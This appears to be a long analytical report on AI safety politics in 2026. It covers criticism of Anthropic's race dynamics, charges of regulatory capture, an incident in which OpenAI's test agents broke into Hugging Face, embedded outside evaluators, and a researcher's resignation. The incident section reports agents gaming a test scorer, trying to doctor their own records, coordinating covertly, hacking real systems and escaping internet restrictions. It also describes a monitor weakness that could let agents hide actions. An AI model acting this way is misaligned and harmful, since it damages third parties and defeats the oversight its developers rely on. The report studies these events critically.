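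In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks the trouble starts with that sincerity. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and staff can justify compromises that help it stay ahead. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

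According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see it as desirable to make progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Carlsmith had heard that some early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He thought its reluctance had been genuine, since it had made sacrifices to hold back, but had not lasted.

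Zarkesh cites two examples of safety policies giving way to competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it reversed its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company keeps no record of what customers do with its models.

He believes Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by producing models whose output Chinese developers used to train their own, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He doesn't estimate how much time the world lost, which would be hard to do because Anthropic's researchers would have worked somewhere else, quite possibly at OpenAI, if the company hadn't existed. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty in imagining the industry without Anthropic.

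Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's justification for its speed affects his former colleagues' judgement. The company justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead, so an employee who comes to think better of OpenAI has to think worse of her own work. That is painful for someone whose identity rests on doing good. He says he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he had called the company's culture a hive mind while he was there, and he now thinks he was prejudiced against Sam Altman.

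Jacob Coxon, another researcher who resigned, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. But he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The Week quotes a former employee who said many staff thought it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. These are the impressions of a few people who left. Those who stayed may know things that make the distrust of OpenAI and China reasonable, and their beliefs may be true even if they are convenient.

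The pressure that Zarkesh describes also affects people who leave. Someone who has given up a very well-paid job probably wants to conclude that he was right to leave. Zarkesh's letter is more convincing because he credits Anthropic with a good deal, including the training delay, publishing valuable alignment research and bringing in outside evaluators.

Zarkesh says Anthropic's competitors have come to share many of its concerns, which might support the company, since a race to the top should have that effect. But OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's computers that summer, which would have worried OpenAI's executives whatever Anthropic did. Zarkesh thinks leading by example has failed because Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to influence. He would like Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

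### Marketing and regulatory capture

Many critics think Anthropic's warnings serve its business. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge. One is that calling the product dangerous advertises it, and another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks, says he accepted in May 2025 that loss of control and job losses were legitimate worries, but thought Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. In August 2026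 he compared a proposed regulator to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected that every model would have to wait for a test, which would slow America down and help China.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the outside evaluators Amodei wants come from a movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece exaggerates in treating the whole AI safety field as the creation of Amodei and his associates, since MIRI was debating strategy with him years before Anthropic existed. The concern about the evaluators' independence is more serious, and the experts who advised Newsom in 2026 shared a version of it.

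Alexander thinks all three versions are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be very stupid. Besides the survey of AI researchers described earlier, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI and began warning about it in 2023. Hinton had worked for Google until then, so he wasn't a complete outsider, but he left to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who dismiss warnings because of money ought to be equally suspicious of his reassurance.

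Alexander's evidence about Amodei is strong too. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the risk of superintelligence. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on safety problems in AI, and in 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He did all this years before he had a product to sell, so he can hardly have invented the danger to sell one.

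Journalists who doubt Anthropic's judgement have also concluded that it is honest. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin and decided that Clark and Amodei weren't faking. So the crudest charge, that Anthropic made up the danger, is almost certainly wrong.

Sincere warnings can still be wrong, however. Plenty of people have sincerely predicted disasters that never came, and the number of worried experts shows only how common the worry is among them. A particular warning needs support from evidence such as the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview.

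Sincere people can also be swayed by their position. In 2017 Amodei wanted to address the arms race by getting companies to cooperate. By 2026 he was leading one of the fastest companies in it and arguing that a safe developer needs to be at the frontier. He had his fear before Anthropic existed, but he may have formed some of his beliefs about what to do later, and Anthropic's success could most easily distort those beliefs. Alexander's history can't rule out that distortion. Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears extinction, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but still objects to the company. According to Albergotti, he thinks its existence makes the problem look manageable and so makes everyone else feel free to build AI.

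Regulatory capture doesn't require dishonesty either, so that charge is best judged by the rules Anthropic supports. SB 53 does little to keep out small competitors, because most of its duties don't apply to them. The leaked bill would have restrained government more than Anthropic's rivals. That looks like ordinary lobbying for light regulation, nearly the opposite of what Sacks accused the company of. He has a better case on export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors, and on slowing the whole industry, which could help whichever company is ahead when the slowdown begins. Both might still be good policies.

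Anthropic isn't the only company with this problem. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh welcomed this as a step towards a shared way of controlling the pace of development, but he also suspected that a limit based on that measure might suit OpenAI. He expects reasonable objections to any measure the companies consider, and he doubts that even Anthropic could tell which of its objections came from a wish to stay ahead.

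## The Hugging Face break-in and the outside evaluators who followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to do it, and the break-in became the best-known AI accident of the year. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic, which considers OpenAI its main rival, both let outside evaluators work on their premises, so a few people could see how these companies build AI without taking a job at one.

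### The break-in

An agent here is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands on a computer. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into practice software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The company had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to find out what the models could do without them.

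OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

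According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They used Hugging Face users' publicly exposed login details to gain further access. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity on its network. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster there. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed login details and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI told the public on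 21 July.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

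Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was clearly unethical, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents crashed an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests two days later.

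### Which warnings it bears out

The break-in most directly supports Anthropic's April warning about AI models' hacking ability and how soon that ability would spread to other developers. The AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. At Hugging Face, the agents broke into a real company running real services, although exposed login details made their job easier.

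The incident also gives some support to the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that training a model to behave well doesn't reliably give it the drives its makers wanted. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible, it found that the model had tried more often to probe surrounding systems and contact other agents as training went on. Training had also reinforced some of the cheating. During the attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected login details and access that might be useful to the group, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But OpenAI had accidentally rewarded cheating and then set the model impossible tasks, which is a simpler explanation for most of this behavior.

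The incident gives less support to people who expect AI to deceive its makers. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They looked for ways to doctor their own records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer. They also got in each other's way. A more capable system might be less clumsy, but this one didn't come close to causing a lasting loss of human control.

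OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get. Her addition is a forecast about future models, and a single incident is weak evidence for it.

Nobody could have learned about this danger by using OpenAI's products. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI later measured the tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce it more than a hundredfold. So a consultant who had installed OpenAI's models at twenty firms would have had good reason to find the danger far-fetched.

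Some employees had the evidence, but the company hadn't put it together. One team had seen the message board in May, yet the leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know about it or understand what the messages meant. Even at OpenAI, seeing the danger required being on the right team and getting the right manager to listen.

METR was already studying the relevant risk before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what newly trained models might get away with inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all cooperated. According to Wiblin, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil Claude trying to start an unauthorised copy of itself unnoticed. METR's researchers didn't work for these companies but could hardly have studied the question without access to them.

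### Pauses and proposals

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during this kind of training and testing, which it hadn't done for ExploitGym. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

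The new precautions didn't prevent another escape. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses delayed the company's work and cost it money, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. However, OpenAI alone decided when each should end.

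Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the two pauses. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate on the same problem. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in immediately, which was the only one of the three steps a company could take alone.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was right that a company can act without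 waiting for its rivals, but that relies on each company recognising trouble in time, which OpenAI had failed to do in June.

### Washington and California

Donald Trump rejected new guardrails within days of Amodei's essay. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

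On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and independent outside evaluation, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't explain how the evaluations should work, as RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes. Companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate the details, and the companies controlled access.

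The next day, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, which suggests that it was not a response to the break-in.

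California responded more forcefully, suing OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access close to that of its staff, but has a different employer. This could avoid much of the credibility problem insiders face, because an evaluator can learn what employees know without owning shares or hoping for a promotion. But the arrangement depends on the company's consent, and the companies were nervous about it.

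According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said a month earlier that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies worried that an evaluator might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October, the company seemed more flexible.

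A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff could talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

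The exclusion of architecture could matter. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, for example, the monitoring that OpenAI now relies on would work less well, and an evaluator would want to know. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the secrets they guard can be the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he preferred six to none. Banks also don't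 choose their examiners, who work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
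- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI presented this as support for its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the work and the choice of the four evaluators, but thought the terms fell far short of what Altman had promised. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour much more broadly.

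According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, but nobody had a good answer.

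The OpenAI staff who noticed the message board in May would have been the obvious people for an evaluator to interview, but an evaluator who had to ask the company for names might never have met them.

Even limited access has been useful, though. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

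Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by two outside partners.

### Pay, publication and the power to stop a release

Anthropic thinks an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's policy is not to take payment for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of the models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. A gift that large probably looks bad to a suspicious reader, but METR needed it to search more than a thousand very long records.

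METR's need for continued access seems a more serious threat to its independence. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by the report's conclusions. METR made a similar admission about its earlier risk report, in which it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One commenter on that report thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company did. METR deserves credit for this disclosure, since few auditors volunteer that a client's goodwill affected their work, but readers still can't tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

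Goodfire is in a different position because its findings are mainly for OpenAI. This looked like contract work to thezvi. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which would suggest that Goodfire values its independence.

The agreements differ most in what the evaluators may publish.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the company can keep from the public |
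|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the break-in | Three people, six days | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on monitoring | Two people with escorts, three weeks | Details beyond a broad summary, and the redactions themselves |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Narrow categories agreed beforehand; METR can criticise the redactions |
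| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI redacted some figures in the report on the break-in and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Outsiders can't check that statement, so readers who rely on it have to trust METR.

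The investigation's scope probably mattered more than the redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at a short period around the attack. The scope excluded the message boards in May, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, and its plans for preventing another incident.

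METR has since proposed that independent investigators should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies will work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access that American crash investigators have. The reader thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't do it voluntarily.

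As the companies and evaluators describe them, none of these agreements lets an evaluator stop a release. At OpenAI, that power belongs to the company's safety and security committee. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, a committee member, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. The update doesn't explain what the committee was worried about. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and publish what the agreement allows, but the company decides what to do about the model.

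If evaluators had a veto, a small non-profit would have to make decisions worth billions of dollars, and companies would presumably negotiate even harder over which non-profit they let in. Amodei's proposal to give this power to government seems more practical, with evaluators supplying evidence. But a government would have to accept the job, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in it.

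State law will settle some of these questions. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo audits, beginning in January 2028, and to publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These companies will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but they will still hire the auditor. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

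## Jacob Coxon's resignation and who believed it

Outside evaluators see what an AI company agrees to show them. Employees see more, and some have resigned so they could talk about it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reported that the post had 159 million views about two days later. More senior people had said much the same for years to far smaller audiences.

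### Earlier departures

Several of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. In May, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, resigned. They had led its team on controlling superintelligence. Leike said the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). William Saunders, who had also worked on controlling superintelligence, compared OpenAI to the Titanic, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity*.

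OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI released most former staff from the agreement that May, after journalists reported on it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

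Another group left in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote in a February letter that "the world is in peril" and went to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he hadn't said why he was leaving.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had therefore helped build models, whereas Leike and Sharma were safety specialists. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One*, and he stayed four months. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Coxon had never before spoken publicly about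 his fears and that this was his first post on X.

Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, printed the text of Coxon's thread. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He said the people building them sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. In his account, many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He hoped American companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

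Coxon's thread was mainly testimony about his colleagues' beliefs. He was well placed to know what they believed, and they could say whether he had got it right. The thread contained no test result, internal document or undisclosed incident, and the one event it cited, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, soon wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. By Newton's count, Hubinger's reply got another 41 million views. Samuel Marks, who leads a different safety team at the company, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

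If Marks is right, Anthropic doesn't fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which managers who rely on other people's results should be the most confident. But Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, so its senior staff may be the people who were already worried when they joined and have stayed the longest.

Hubinger and Coxon made slightly different claims. Coxon meant the decade ending in 2030, and Hubinger meant the one ending in 2036. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, Hubinger also explained that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he feared a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. Coxon agreed about present models, though many of the people who saw only his post won't have heard that. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, in an interview quoted by International Business Times'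 *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Listeners may later hold Coxon's warning against him. A listener who starts out 50% confident that Hubinger is well calibrated, and takes his estimate as exactly 10%, should still be 47% confident after ten safe years. Coxon's post gave no probability. A listener with the same starting confidence in him who took "could" to mean 50% would drop to 33% if 2030 passed safely, and one who heard a flat prediction would stop believing him altogether.

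### Why this warning spread

| Person | Job | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Led alignment research at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | 159 million in about two days |

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the figures for Leike and Sharma. X counts repeat views, so the number of views can exceed the number of people who saw a post, and it doesn't measure how many of them agreed. Even so, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

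Coxon's technical role explains little of the response to his resignation. Geoffrey Hinton and Leike had given similar warnings, and both were far senior to him. Perhaps audiences find a worried builder more surprising than a worried safety specialist. Yet Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recounts that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast. Clark was a much more important builder than Coxon, but he also said he wasn't sure, and uncertain statements don't spread as well.

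The equity seems a better explanation at first. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. Psychologists have found that a speaker's stake affects how persuasive he is. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) attributed arguments about the power of the courts to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he did as well as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

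Coxon's sacrifice may have made people trust him more once they heard of it, but it can't have started the spread of his posts. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Coxon gave the interview about his shares the next day. Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million in 2024 without causing anything similar.

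The experiment also depended on readers knowing which side a criminal would favour, but people disagree about whether warnings help or hurt AI companies. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Someone who thinks a warning advertises the product will see his post as good for those shares, while someone who thinks it invites regulation will see the post as bad for them. Critics' charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing therefore removes much of the credit a speaker could otherwise earn by arguing against his own interest.

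Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that resignations like Coxon's are common, but that this time current employees publicly confirmed some of the claims. Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee. Hubinger in particular was telling the public that his employer had no plan for its most dangerous product while the company was preparing to sell shares.

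But Hubinger had made similar remarks for years, including in a talk in 2022, and few people outside the field had noticed. By September 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, so listeners had real examples of an AI doing something nobody had asked for.

Lichtenberg thinks the backlash against data centres made people more receptive to the warning. Pollsters found that Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, at about the time Sharma resigned, and by September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. People who already resented the industry over their electricity bills had a reason to pass on a warning about it.

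The summer's incidents and the general mood probably explain most of the effect of Coxon's resignation, and the endorsements built on them. But these factors don't fully explain it. In July, after the break-ins, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, some of them very senior, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development. That letter also had plenty of endorsements, but it had less effect. It was about "deliberately pacing" AI development, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all.

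Luck probably explains some of the rest. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. An accident of timing can start a cascade, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 159 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

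Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had treated AI regulation as a threat to new companies, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. A reporter for Fortune (2026), who reads such warnings for work, complained that this one, like earlier ones, left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

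### Whether building AI counts as expertise

The science writer Philip Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a political scramble. He complains in Prospect that journalists hardly asked why the people who make a technology should know best what it will do to society. Emily Bender, a linguist he quotes, objects that the press believes insiders whether they boast or warn, and puts everyone else in the "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise to count.

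This is a good objection. Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how governments, armies and companies behave, and three years of pretraining research doesn't teach anyone much about that. AI researchers also don't have a good record of forecasting in their own field. Ball recalls that in 1956 some of the field's founders expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. It took 41 years for a computer to beat the world chess champion, and that computer was built specifically for chess.

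But the objection weakens some of Coxon's claims much more than others. He is a good witness to what his colleagues think and a fair one on how quickly models are improving. He has no special authority on whether countries could agree to a ban. A political scientist would know more about that, though less about what a model might do during training. Ball also doubts that AI is conscious, as do most scientists who study consciousness. But the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on consciousness, because agents can do harm, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did, whether or not they are conscious.

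Axios argues for listening to insiders for a different reason, because they see models the public hasn't seen. It also admits that their warnings are too vague to check. Coxon's access gives some reason to take him seriously, but he would have been more convincing if he had described something he saw.

Other computer scientists disagree with him on technical grounds. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport thinks Hubinger was really talking about one narrow type of system: an agent with hacking tools, no guardrails and few checks, left to run unsupervised for days. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without trouble. Newport wants the companies to stop making the dangerous kind, and he thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

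The Hugging Face attack closely fits Newport's description. But he misreads Hubinger, who had said he was worried about self-improving AI and not about present systems. The category Newport describes may also be wider than he thinks, because another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training later in September. Companies also want agents that can work alone for days on useful jobs, so they could lose a lot by giving them up.

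### Sincere people who share the same beliefs

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. "But, also, just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them," he writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online arguments about clear thinking. In his view, its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

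Karpf calls them fanatics, but the argument holds without the insult. If ten colleagues learned the same arguments from the same websites, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the conclusion separately. Hubinger's endorsement shows that Coxon described Anthropic accurately, but it adds little evidence that Anthropic's staff are right.

However, AI Impacts' survey found many worried people outside that circle, among academics who don't specialise in safety. They may have absorbed some of the same arguments, but Karpf can hardly explain all their concern by friendship.

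Karpf also says these insiders want the industry to regulate itself. That doesn't describe Coxon, who had written that a private company shouldn't be making such a gamble at all. The resignation didn't impress Karpf either, because he expected Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Money from that field could give a former employee a reason to keep warning. But Karpf was guessing, and a job offer after the post would not show that Coxon wrote it to get one.

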